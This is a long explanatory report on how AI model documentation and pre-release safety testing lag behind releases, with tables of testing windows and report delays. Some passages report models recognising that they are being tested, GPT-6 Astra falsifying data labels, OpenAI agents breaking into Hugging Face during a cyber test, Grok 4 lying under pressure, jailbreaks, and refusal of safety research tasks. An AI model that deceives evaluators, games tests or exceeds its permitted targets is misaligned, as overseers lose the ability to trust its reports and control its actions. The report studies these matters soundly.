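# The delay between the release of AI models and the documentation of what they do

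## What is documented when an AI model is released, and how the delay is measured

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can predict everything it will do, so its developer has to test it and publish the results. A company can release a model to millions of people before it has finished the tests or the report, and those people then rely on a product that nobody has fully described.

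When a model's documentation is late, different readers lack different information. A hospital that wants the model to summarise patient notes needs to know what uses the developer intended, which languages it tested, and how often the summaries were wrong. A regulator needs to know which dangerous abilities the developer looked for, what it found, and what safeguards are in place. An academic checking those findings needs the exact version and test settings, because a different score on another version would not show that the original result was wrong.

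People often can't find a model's documentation. Some reports come out after the model does, and some never come out. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), the existing documentation is scattered across white papers, code repositories, model pages and blog posts, and often isn't updated when the model changes. Institutions such as hospitals, schools and public agencies therefore can't see what differs between versions, according to the same paper. Researchers may also lack a fixed version to study. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user asked the company for a dated version of GPT-5's fast model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results". The user added that OpenAI could keep the built-in instructions private as long as the version stayed the same.

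### What "the model" refers to

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. After the main training run, they usually adjust the model further to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, which produces more checkpoints. Outside testers may therefore receive a different checkpoint from the one customers get.

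Customers access a model over the internet by naming either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version without the user changing anything. Google's aliases for its Gemini models always point to the latest stable model and switch automatically when a newer one arrives, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. An alias can also stand for one member of a family. When OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, the name `gpt-5.6` pointed to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

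Aliases and snapshots can have similar names. On Anthropic's service, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that from the 4.6 generation onward, a name without a date refers to a single fixed version. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but can change the software around them, including the router that directs requests and the classifiers that screen for unsafe content. It warns that these changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour.

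Test results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Many current models can be set to do more or less reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting on offer, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the maximum, to find the upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but a customer who runs the model at full effort gets a capability score for that setting and a safety score for a different one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the format of the questions can also shift measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and that a tester who has used only one format cannot predict the size of the shift. A safety score published promptly but without its test settings is therefore hard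 to use.

### From the model card to the system card

The standard document for all this began as a very short one. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, started from a pattern they had seen in commercial systems: the errors came to light only after release, when the people they harmed complained. One of their examples was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face the commercial recognition systems failed to detect. They proposed that every released model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages in which the developer describes the model's intended use, test results and known limits. It had nine sections:

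- Model details: who built it, when, which version this is and how it differs from earlier ones.
- Intended use, including uses the developer considers out of scope.
- Factors that might change performance, such as the age or skin type of the people in a photograph, the camera, or the lighting.
- Metrics: which measures of performance the developer chose, and why.
- Evaluation data.
- Training data, or at least its broad make-up where the developer cannot share more.
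- Quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the factors above and by combinations of them.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations, including tests that still need doing.

The version entry matters a good deal, as one of the two sample cards shows. It covered a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, and it compared version 1 with version 5. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly. A card for version 1 would have misled anyone using version 5, and a card for version 5 would have been even more misleading for anyone using version 1. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers need to update the card with each new release. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits alongside the cards.

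A card for one model also leaves out the rest of the system that the model belongs to. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta (February 2022), describes a card for the whole system. Its example is a system that ranks posts. Separate components process text, images and video and together produce the ranking, so describing each model on its own would not explain the result. The system card has a diagram of the whole system, links to the model card of each component, and a worked example that follows one input through to the end. Teams keep retraining and replacing the component models, and the paper identifies the need to revise the card by hand every time as an unsolved problem.

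OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, credited both ideas in a footnote but differed from them. It covered the model, months of testing with more than 50 experts, usage policies and monitoring. OpenAI called it "not comprehensive" and said it did not cover GPT-4's image abilities. A system card now means a longer report on a model, its safeguards and the tests behind the decision to release it. Some companies call this a safety report.

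Companies still use different names for these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for their frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. Meta had 22 cards, most of which explained how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Microsoft published "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly kept using model cards. The number of companies that "publish a system card" therefore depends on which of these documents qualify.

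Many of these reports are based on a safety framework, the developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applies the framework across models and reports each model's results in its system card.

### One model, seven dates

A hypothetical example makes the measures easier to understand. A developer trains a model called Tern over the winter and releases it in March 2026.

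| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from release |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Main training ends; the developer saves checkpoint A | −56 |
| 26 January | The developer's staff start using checkpoint A in their own work | −42 |
| 16 February | An outside tester gets access to checkpoint A | −21 |
| 2 March | After further training, the developer saves checkpoint B | −7 |
| 9 March | The developer releases checkpoint B as a snapshot, with the alias `tern` pointing to it, and publishes the system card | 0 |
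| 27 April | First update: `tern` now points to a new snapshot | +49 |
| 9 November | The first independent study of the March snapshot appears | +245 |

Three measures come out of these dates.

- The evaluation window is the time between a tester's first access and the release. From 16 February to 9 March is 21 days.
- The publication lag is the date of the card minus the date of release. Here both are 9 March, so it is 0 days.
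- The evaluation lag is the time between the release and the publication of an independent study that tests the model. From 9 March to 9 November is 245 days.

Each number needs a qualification. The outside tester spent all 21 days on checkpoint A and had no time with checkpoint B, the version customers received. The developer had a week with checkpoint B. The window also excludes the 42 days when staff were already working with Tern, long before the public had any description of it. A developer with plenty of time can still test the final version late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it more than six months later, on 14 March 2023 (the release date is from *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm MoFo). But the internal adversarial testing that OpenAI reported for the launch version took place on 10 March, four days before release, though the company had tested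 similar versions earlier.

A model card that is never published has no publication date, so its lag can't be measured. If the average lag across models includes only published cards, a developer who publishes one card a month late looks worse than a developer who publishes none. A fair comparison has to count the missing cards separately.

Much of the evaluation lag can be time spent waiting for a journal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that test AI models, uses a default of 180 days for this wait, close to the median time between submission and publication in the papers it covers. With that default, Tern's 245 days split into 65 for testing and writing, up to 13 May, and 180 for review and publication. The researchers worked quickly, but by the time their study was published, `tern` had been pointing to a different snapshot for 196 days.

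### What a lag of zero can hide

Tern's developer has a perfect record on publication lag, but the publication date does not show whether the card meets the needs of the hospital, the regulator and the academic.

A prompt and well-presented card can still leave things out. Suppose the developer tested Tern only in English and the card doesn't mention other languages. The hospital treats many patients whose notes are in Spanish, so the card omits the risk the hospital most needs to weigh. Such gaps are common. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the cards it examined stated the intended uses, while fewer discussed inappropriate uses or limitations such as the languages a model supports. The essay *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* cites a larger count by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who examined 32,111 model descriptions on the sharing site Hugging Face and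 found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those developers filled in least often.

The card may be about a different version. Tern's card prints the outside tester's results, which come from checkpoint A, but customers have checkpoint B. The extra training may have made B safer, as the developer intended, but the tester's results cannot show it. Testing an earlier version is not a fault in itself. OpenAI reported on two versions of GPT-4 and named both, so readers could tell which findings belonged to which. It explained that it often described the early version because that version showed the risks with few safeguards in place. Tern's card is at fault because it gives one set of results under one name, and the regulator takes them for results about the product on sale.

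A card that was accurate at release can also go out of date. On 27 April the alias `tern` moves to a different version. The card is as accurate about the March snapshot as before, but customers who call `tern` are now using something else. If the developer doesn't disclose the change, this is a silent update. A report can also go out of date without any change to the weights. If the developer gives Tern the ability to browse the web, a description of the model alone may stay accurate while the risks of the whole system change. OpenAI has acknowledged this limit. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, it described system cards as covering safety metrics "at launch". It has since published addenda and dated updates for its GPT-6 models on its *Deployment safety* page.

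Mistakes also complicate the measurement, because a company may publish a document on release day and correct errors in it later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the same day, 3 September 2026. The card's change log records that on 9 September the company clarified how some of its alignment tests related to the model's training. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original runs wrongly. The delay was therefore 0 days for the card and 19 days for the correct HealthBench scores. Outsiders can work this out only because OpenAI keeps a public log. A company that corrected its figures without one, or never corrected them, would appear to have a shorter delay.

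Aiming for a publication lag of zero could even make reports worse. Suppose Tern's developer had kept the release date but held back the card for two weeks to test checkpoint B in English and Spanish, then published it on 23 March. The lag would have been 14 days instead of 0. The first customers would have had nothing to read for those two weeks, which is a real drawback, especially for a hospital that started using the model on the first day. After that, everyone would have had a report on the right model.

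## How little time there is to test a model before release

An outside tester had 21 days with Tern, the hypothetical model from the previous section, before its release. Testers of real models usually get less time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, reports that outside testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, and that the developer decides whether they get any.

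### From checkpoint to launch

Testing starts when the developer has a checkpoint close enough to the finished model to be worth testing. Outside testers then need access to it. OpenAI gave them secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary accounts, activity logs and non-disclosure agreements among the precautions a company might take when giving access, and notes that the company may have nobody free who knows how to set them up.

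Once they have access, the testers try prompts and tools, run their tests, work out why some broke, and run those again. They write up what they found, the developer adds its own results, and somebody decides whether to launch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released on 5 February 2026, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate team reviewed and criticised it. The report and the criticism then went to the chief executive and the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, who together decided which level of safeguards the model needed.

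Some of this work can overlap. Several organisations can test the same checkpoint in the same week, and the developer can test early checkpoints while training continues. But reviewers have to wait for a written report, and no one can test the final version until training ends. If training overruns by a week and the launch date doesn't move, testers have one week less to test the final version.

A single test can also be slow. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model try to break into a web browser while experts supervised. The model succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Extra staff would hardly have shortened either run, because the rules of the test barred them from helping the model.

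Late changes to a model or its safeguards can make completed tests out of date. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test that configuration. OpenAI was right to fix the flaw, but the institute's result then applied to safeguards that had been replaced, and the evidence for the new ones came from OpenAI, which wanted to launch the model.

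Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the version they test is further from the one customers will get. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-business-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to it. Anthropic dealt with this partly by testing several checkpoints of Opus 4.6, including some without the safety training, and using the highest score that any of them reached on its tests of dangerous capabilities. That gives a cautious estimate of what the model can do, but it is less useful for judging how the released version behaves, because safety training changes behaviour. The UK institute also tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Such a check takes much less time than repeating the whole test, but the tester must still have access at the end.

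### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, has the fullest list of pre-release testing periods. Chen compiled it with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked the results, and advises readers to consult the original reports. The figures for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, confirms the date it got access to GPT-5. The table adds GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's system card. Of the other testers, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US government.

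| Model and release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
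| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Some of these figures cover the full evaluation window, while others count only the days a tester spent working. For GPT-5, both numbers are public. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR spent about three weeks of that 28-day window testing. The UK institute started on Opus 4.5 on 13 November and worked for 8 days of an 11-day window. For Sonnet 4.5, the window was seven days, from 22 to 29 September. Charnock and colleagues put the testers' time at less than a week in one place and at one week in another, and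 the public record doesn't allow much more precision.

The table is also not a representative sample. Many models had outside tests of unpublished length, and different testers can have different access to the same model. The table does not show a steady decline in testing time, since METR had four times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. Some earlier testers may have had longer still. OpenAI's outside testers started on GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release on 13 May, although Chen warns that OpenAI did not state how long any one of them had access.

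GPT-5 has the longest documented testing period before release among the recent models, at four weeks. That equals the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests.

### What testers can do in a few days

Testers who have one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They can try known prompting tricks and run public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, build the software that lets a model work through a long task with tools, or repeat the runs that failed. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't have time to bring it out.

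A few days can be enough to run a test that already exists. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6 and used tasks it had ready to check whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when set to work inside a simulated AI company. It found no case of sabotage, and found that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. The institute also listed what it had not covered, such as sabotage too rare to show up in a small number of scenarios.

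Apollo Research received one checkpoint of the same model on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. It found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. This undermines such tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments to learn much, and that these would take a significant amount of time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and in a summary written jointly with Anthropic it asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

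With more time, Apollo could have built those experiments, but they might not have worked. A model that mentions being in a test less often may still be better at recognising one. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of the UK institute's interactions, far less than its predecessors. Yet when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor.

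Seven months later Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra in three days, and this time it reported results. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days was evidently enough to run many tests, but interpreting them was harder, because 41% of Astra's samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, and 51% at the highest, mentioned the possibility of a test. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model, given these mentions and the short testing window.

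The UK institute ran short of time on Astra as well. It measured how far the model could control or leave out its written reasoning, which matters because OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But it couldn't complete the tests of the model as an agent carrying out tasks step by step. In a separate simulation, Astra attacked outside software projects to solve a cyber security exercise. When OpenAI published the card, the institute was still running experiments to find out whether the model had done so because it realised the targets weren't real.

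### When the old tests stop working

Testers often spend part of the short time before release building the tests. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing cyber tests. Most of its automated tests of AI research ability were also saturated.

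For the research tests, Anthropic fell back mainly on surveying its own staff. It asked 16 of them whether better software around the model could make it a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five answered that this was likely or already possible, although Anthropic's final count was 0 of 16. A survey is quick, but this one collected the opinions of a few employees about their employer's product. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the confusion and then gone ahead "on the basis of vibes". He is right that passing a saturated test gives little information about the next threshold, though his complaint is harsh given that Anthropic published the weakness itself and decided to write an additional report on the risk of sabotage.

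Replacing a benchmark is slow partly because the new questions have to be ones the model hasn't seen in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high, because on one task the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. So it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The company could not have completed this test before the summer, and it released the model on 3 September.

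In biology, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the most dangerous level of capability and introduced three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data. It expects to change the new tests' methods and thresholds as it learns more. The first results from a new test are hard to interpret because testers have little experience of what a given score means in practice.

### Studies that outlast the model

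The slowest tests involve people. To find out whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a researcher would ideally compare how people with and without the model perform in real laboratory work. Developers use quicker substitutes before a launch. In one, Anthropic asked experts with doctoral-level training to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus.

| Model helping the experts | Days allowed | Average score | Critical errors per protocol |
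|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 seems to have been less useful than Opus 4.5, the model it replaced. But the experts who used Opus 4.5 had an extra day, and results improved with the number of days across all three trials. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the differences. Its decision didn't depend on the comparison because all three error counts were far above its 1.8 limit for concern, but counts closer to that limit would have been hard to interpret.

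*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) is the full version of such a study. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025. The models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence about real laboratory work than any set of written questions, but the paper came out in the same month as Opus 4.6 and tested models that were already more than half a year old, so it can't show whether the newer models would have helped.

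Developers can't wait for studies of this length without delaying a model's release by months. OpenAI provisionally treated GPT-6 Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, applied the corresponding safeguards, and noted that laboratory studies might still change that conclusion. This approach is cautious as long as the developer assumes the model is dangerous until the studies are done.

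### How many teams it would take

Testers also have to keep up with the number of models. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, treating a family of models launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026, when there were 23 releases. Segreto missed at least one model, Meta's Muse Spark, so the true gap is slightly shorter.

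Suppose that a thorough test takes 28 calendar days, that each team tests one model at a time, and that a new model arrives every 8 days. The average number of models under test is the length of a test divided by the gap between arrivals:

28 ÷ 8 = 3.5

If a new model arrives every 8 days and each one occupies a team for 28 days, the work requires 3.5 teams on average, so fewer than four will fall behind. With four teams, the first is free on day 28, four days before the fifth model arrives. With three teams, the fourth model arrives on day 24 and waits four days, the seventh waits 8 days, and the tenth waits 12. The wait grows by four days with every three models, so after a year a new model would wait about eight weeks before anyone started on it.

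Four teams may not be enough in practice, because releases come in clusters and a team of biologists can't take over a cyber security test when the other team is busy. The four teams would also cover only one kind of test. But not every model has to be tested equally thoroughly, and a small update may need much less than 28 days. If a test takes 7 days, the same sum gives 0.875, and a single team can just about keep up. Short windows therefore let a small organisation cover many models, though it tests each one less deeply.

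Hiring more teams removes the queue, but each result still arrives 28 days after a team gets the model. This delay matters more as individual companies release models more often. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 35. At Anthropic's 2026 average, a 28-day test that began on the day a model came out would finish one day before the next release.

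### Competition, and decisions to wait

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from weeks or months to a few days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Citing the report, EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a reference site, compares more than six months for GPT-4 with less than a week for o3, a reduction of over 95%. The report is good evidence that some people at OpenAI had less time than before, but it only weakly supports that percentage. The six months are the whole period between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and OpenAI never said how long individual testers had. The figure for o3 comes from the newspaper's sources and may be right for some testers, but METR spent at least 15 days on that model.

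Whether competition caused the short testing periods is harder to establish. Segreto argues that a company which slows down loses customers to its rivals within a quarter, but gives no figures. Anthropic has admitted that its staff used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to repair the software for testing that same model and to analyse the results, but has not explained why time was short. The company warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, but judged the risk small in this case because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own. Even a company with no competitors might give outside testers only a short period, because their access can leak trade secrets and takes up staff time.

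Companies sometimes delay a release, but outside testers may not get any of the extra time. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The outside tester Apollo still had only three days with the model.

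Anthropic announced a longer delay in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. That is longer than most of the documented evaluation windows, but the rule restricts only one internal use of the model and does not by itself give outside testers access.

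## Reports that arrive late, say little or never appear

Some companies publish their test results on the day they release a model, and others take weeks. OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers in April 2025.

The table gives the publication lag for twelve releases, counted from the first day customers or partner organisations could use the model. This includes releases the company called previews or experiments, because the model's mistakes affect users either way. SpaceXAI is the later business name of xAI.

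| Model | First outside use | Card or report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No date to measure |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 at most |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
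| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| Meta Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 at most |

Late reports attract more attention than prompt ones, so the table probably contains too many of them and can't show how common delays are.

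Some of the dates are also uncertain. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives only the date of its last update, 20 August, so xAI may have published an earlier version. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) found no card as of 17 July, and xAI did not answer questions about whether one existed. The card therefore appeared more than a week, and at most 42 days, after the model's release.

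Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public list, also gives the date of each card's latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, 94 days after the model's release, but the first card appeared after 22 days. The list gives 19 May 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so that card existed by then but may have first appeared earlier. The date for Gemini 4 Argon may also be that of a revision.

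For Grok 4.5, the launch date is uncertain. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, while Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, put the public launch on 9 July, with access through the coding tool Cursor a day earlier. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, which would make the lag five days from Park's public launch date. Park criticised SpaceXAI for releasing the model without a card, and handyai's *Model Drop* noted the same gap. Both were right when they wrote, but Park's headline still read "Without a Model Card" in September, so claims that a card is missing also need a date.

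### What readers didn't know in the meantime

A three-week delay matters more if the report contains something users would have wanted to know, as Meta's report on Muse Spark did. On launch day, Meta wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its tests showed "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". It also published some specific findings that day. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the model refused 98% of requests on a test about biological weapons, and that Apollo Research had never seen a model recognise so often that it was in a test.

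Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 20 days later, gave a fuller account. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons on the company's own scale. The launch-day safety post did not mention this. The report also described a remaining weakness to an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns of conversation. The attacker got Muse Spark to break the content rules 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta describes the report as a record of the tests behind its decision to launch, so the company must have had most of these results by 8 April.

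Readers waited up to six weeks for the equivalent information about Grok 4. In July, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". In the August card, xAI named biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the programming interface and 71% on the web, while human experts scored 22.1%. The model also lied on 43% of the questions in a test of honesty under pressure.

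The August card may not describe the model that people used in July. It covers the versions "now available to our customers", and since the launch xAI had changed the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. xAI says such instructions greatly reduce harmful answers and deception. A card published on 9 July would have recorded how the model behaved under the original instructions.

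### Promises without a date

Critics of late reports often accuse companies of breaking promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that Google and other leading developers agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best models of the time. Each report was to cover safety tests (including tests of dangerous capabilities, where publishing them was responsible), significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

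In October 2023, Google also accepted a voluntary G7 code under which companies are meant to report publicly on what their systems can do and where people should not use them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google, xAI and others promised to disclose capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, and to explain what part outsiders played in assessing the risks. The Seoul text allowed companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

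None of these texts set a deadline for a model's report. The Seoul commitments did set one for the safety framework, which each company was to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company that published a model's report three weeks after the model's release therefore missed no agreed date. The critics still reasonably argue that a promise to report on a public release means little if the report can come after people have decided whether to use the model. But their argument is based on the purpose of the promise, and it is much stronger against a company that never publishes than against one that publishes late.

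In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, published by the campaign group PauseAI. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and say when they had worked. The Seoul text included neither a definition of deployment nor a timeline for publishing reports.

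Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and stood by its testing and reporting. It added that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. The company had earlier declined to say whether the institute had taken part. It did not explain why the card had taken three weeks.

### Previews, and models that aren't "frontier"

Google had at least some results for Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch. On 2 April 2025, a week after the release, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had completed its "development evaluations and assurance evaluations" beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". A six-page card followed two weeks later. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, suggested that Google either had not finished testing or had a new policy of holding back results until the model was available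 to all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

There is some evidence for the second explanation. Google was calling the model a preview, although it was offering it widely to American college students. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company planned one detailed technical report for the whole model family, after general release. Models that never leave the experimental stage can go without a model card. Google's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote that the company released it "as an experimental model only". Yet Google had tested that model for dangerous capabilities and used the results for comparison in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

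Bankston's first explanation could also be partly right. Google's card separates the tests required by its safety framework from the two kinds that the spokesperson named. Google runs the framework tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and uses the results for one model to judge whether the next is likely to be dangerous. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had persuaded it that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before completing the framework tests on it, without breaking its own rules.

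By 9 May the card had grown well beyond six pages and reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyber security in testing. Google sets these thresholds below the level at which it would require stronger safeguards, as an early warning. A security team deciding whether to adopt the model would have wanted to see this result, though it doesn't mean that the release was dangerous.

A company can reasonably publish less about a preview, because it may change the model after hearing from its first users, and a detailed report on the early version would soon be out of date. But cards can be updated quickly. Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and revised the card three days later. To save time, it repeated only some of the cyber security tests and relied on the March version's results for biological weapons, AI research and deception. An abbreviated card like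 this gives preview users something to read, provided it states which results come from the older version, as Google's did.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not documenting GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. The White House commitment partly supports this, since it covers only models more powerful than the best available. But Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety tests had found that GPT-4o posed certain risks, though below the level that would have stopped its release. Without a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't tell whether the newer model had crossed that level.

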